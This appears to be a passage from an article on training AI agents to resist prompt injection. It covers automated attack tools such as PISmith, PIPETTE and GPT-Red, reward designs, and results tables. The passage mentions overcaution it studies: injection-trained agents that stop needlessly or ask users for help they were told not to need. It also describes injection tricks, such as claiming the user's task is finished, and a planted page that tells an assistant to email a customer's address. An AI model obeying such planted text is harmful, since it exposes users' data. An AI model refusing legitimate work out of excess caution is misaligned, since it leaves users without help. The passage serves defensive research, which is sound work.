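| Llama 8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models and produced a more vulnerable agent in three of the four comparisons, but two of those three gaps are only one or two tasks. Even the third, between 19 and 11, would occur by chance roughly one time in ten if the two agents were equally vulnerable. The results are good evidence that the extra successful attacks did not make the agent safer, and weaker evidence that they made it less safe.

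### Rewordings of a few techniques

He and colleagues think many of the extra successes were reworded versions of the same few techniques. Rewarding a tool for every hijacking encourages it to keep using a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools also include an incentive for variety, but it applies to the text of the attacks rather than the technique. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool satisfied it by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant sentences.

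The researchers checked this explanation by having a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. Software grouped the descriptions into techniques, and another model graded, from 0 to 1, how fully those techniques explained a family of attacks that the tools had not produced. The grade should rise as a tool discovers new techniques. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's grade levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stalled or fell after the first two of nine rounds, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60.

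Nobody has compared the grading model's scores with human judgment. He and colleagues do not claim that a narrow range of techniques is the only reason the weaker agents were weaker. PIPETTE also collected the most injections, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, so its better results could come from the variety of its injections, their number, or both.

Companies that train much larger models have run into the same problem. Damianakis and Psounis report that an OpenAI attack model settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. Anthropic found that training Claude to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text a user had pasted in. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises customers to ask a vendor how many distinct techniques its testing covered, because thousands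 of successful attacks may be copies of a few.

### Rewarding a new technique

PIPETTE keeps a list of the techniques it has found and pays its attack model a bonus for adding to it:

bonus = s × (1 − E)

Here s is 1 if the injection hijacked the agent and 0 if it failed, and E grades how fully the known techniques explain the injection. A successful rewording with E = 0.95 gets a reward of 0.05, while a successful injection with E = 0.2 gets 0.8. A strange injection that fails gets nothing, which keeps the model from writing nonsense just to be novel. The software updates the list of known techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the old entries, so the model gains little by returning to an earlier trick.

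The second half of PIPETTE trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it and whether every tool call it plans serves a goal the user authorised. Tool outputs may supply information for that goal but may not add a new one. AlignmentCheck has a separate judge answer a similar question. PIPETTE's agent answers it in its own reasoning, so a task on Qwen3-4B took at most 0.62 seconds longer than without the defence, but the model that reads the hostile text also has to judge it.

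A single reward for a whole task gives poor guidance, because an agent that gives up gets the same 0 as an agent that obeys the attacker. An agent can then learn to stop whenever a page looks suspicious. PIPETTE therefore also scores each token the agent writes:

r = ln(P(token | told to ignore the injection) / P(token | told to follow it))

The software can calculate this because, during training, it has a record of which text is the injection. Suppose a courier's page tells the imaginary shop's assistant to email the customer's address to a stranger. If the token that starts a refund call has a probability of 0.6 under the first instruction and 0.2 under the second, its score is 1.1. If the token that starts the email has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5, its score is −3.9. After subtracting the average and capping extreme values, the software adds a tenth of each score to the result for the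 whole task. Qwen3-4B completed 63 of 97 harmless tasks when retrained with these token scores and 59 when retrained without them.

### Results on four models

He and colleagues tested the full system on four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Each cell gives the figures before and after training. The adaptive column shows results for the more successful of the two rewriting attacks.

| Model | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Hard tasks hijacked by adaptive attacks, of 40 | Harmless tasks completed, of 97 |
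|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.29% → 0.48% | Not reported | 60 → 63 |
| Llama 8B | 13.48% → 0.43% | 7 → 1 | 39 → 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.71% → 0.48% | 28 → 2 | 91 → 90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.29% → 2.24% | 37 → 4 | 49 → 48 |

After training, fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on three of the models, but adaptive attackers still hijacked up to 10% of the hard tasks. Each model completed at most one fewer harmless task than before training. Under adaptive attack, Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's own task in 35 or 36 of 40 cases, down from 39.

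The comparison with Prompt Guard shows why task completion matters. On Qwen3-4B, Prompt Guard let through 0.24% of attempts at a fixed attack that imitates the formatting of a conversation, while PIPETTE let through 1.43%. But the software around Prompt Guard discarded every flagged output, including the information the user had asked for, so the agent completed only 16.19% of users' tasks, compared with 58.10% with PIPETTE and 31.90% with no defence. An attacker could stop such an agent from working by planting text that sets off the detector.

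Fixed attacks had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen3-4B on all 40 hard tasks, so the 10% hijacking rate is not an estimate for ordinary use. With so few tasks, four hijackings are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 24%. The adaptive attacks relied on a model with only 4 billion parameters and had no instructions aimed at PIPETTE's method, so a stronger attacker might do better. PIPETTE goes through the cycle only once, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only in the retrained agent.

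### Training the agent to act as if the injection were absent

RAISED, an October 2026 method from Dhouib and colleagues, focuses on the agent's usefulness. In their example, an agent changing a user's password needs a code sent to the user's inbox. The original model fetches the code and finishes the task. A model trained against injections with earlier methods stops and asks the user for the code, even though it was told to finish without help. Such training constantly penalises the model for following directions in tool outputs and rarely rewards it for following legitimate ones.

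RAISED has the model invent its own tasks, many of which require acting on guidance from a tool. The model solves each task, then writes injections for the tool outputs without seeing the user's request. A copy of the model trains on versions with and without the injections, learning in both cases to match the next-token probabilities the original model produced on the clean version. This teaches the copy to ignore the injections while still using the rest of the input.

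On AgentDojo, RAISED cut the success rate of attacks on Google's Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. Under attack, the agent completed 80.5% of users' tasks, up from 64.0%. It lost one percentage point on harmless tasks, while an earlier method with similar resistance lost seven. Dhouib and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, so it is unclear whether RAISED would withstand the rewriting attacks that PIPETTE faced. Adaptive tests would be especially useful because RAISED does not reward the model for varying the injections it writes.

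### The same cycle on GPT-5.6

OpenAI has applied the cycle to its public models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack model trained at the same time as a varied group of defenders. The attacker is rewarded for a valid hijacking, and a defender for resisting one and finishing its task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working, so the attacker has to find new ones. PIPETTE instead trains its attacker against a single fixed model. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors in training every production model since GPT-5.2.

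OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, failed a sixth as often on the company's hardest test of direct injection as its best model from four months earlier, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). Attacks using text that imitates the model's own reasoning succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and now succeed less than 10% of the time. OpenAI measured no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

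GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol in only 0.05% of attempts. That figure overstates the model's robustness because the model trained on attacks from the same source. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of a stronger set of injections still succeed, which is probably a better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company because criminals could use it to attack other people's agents.
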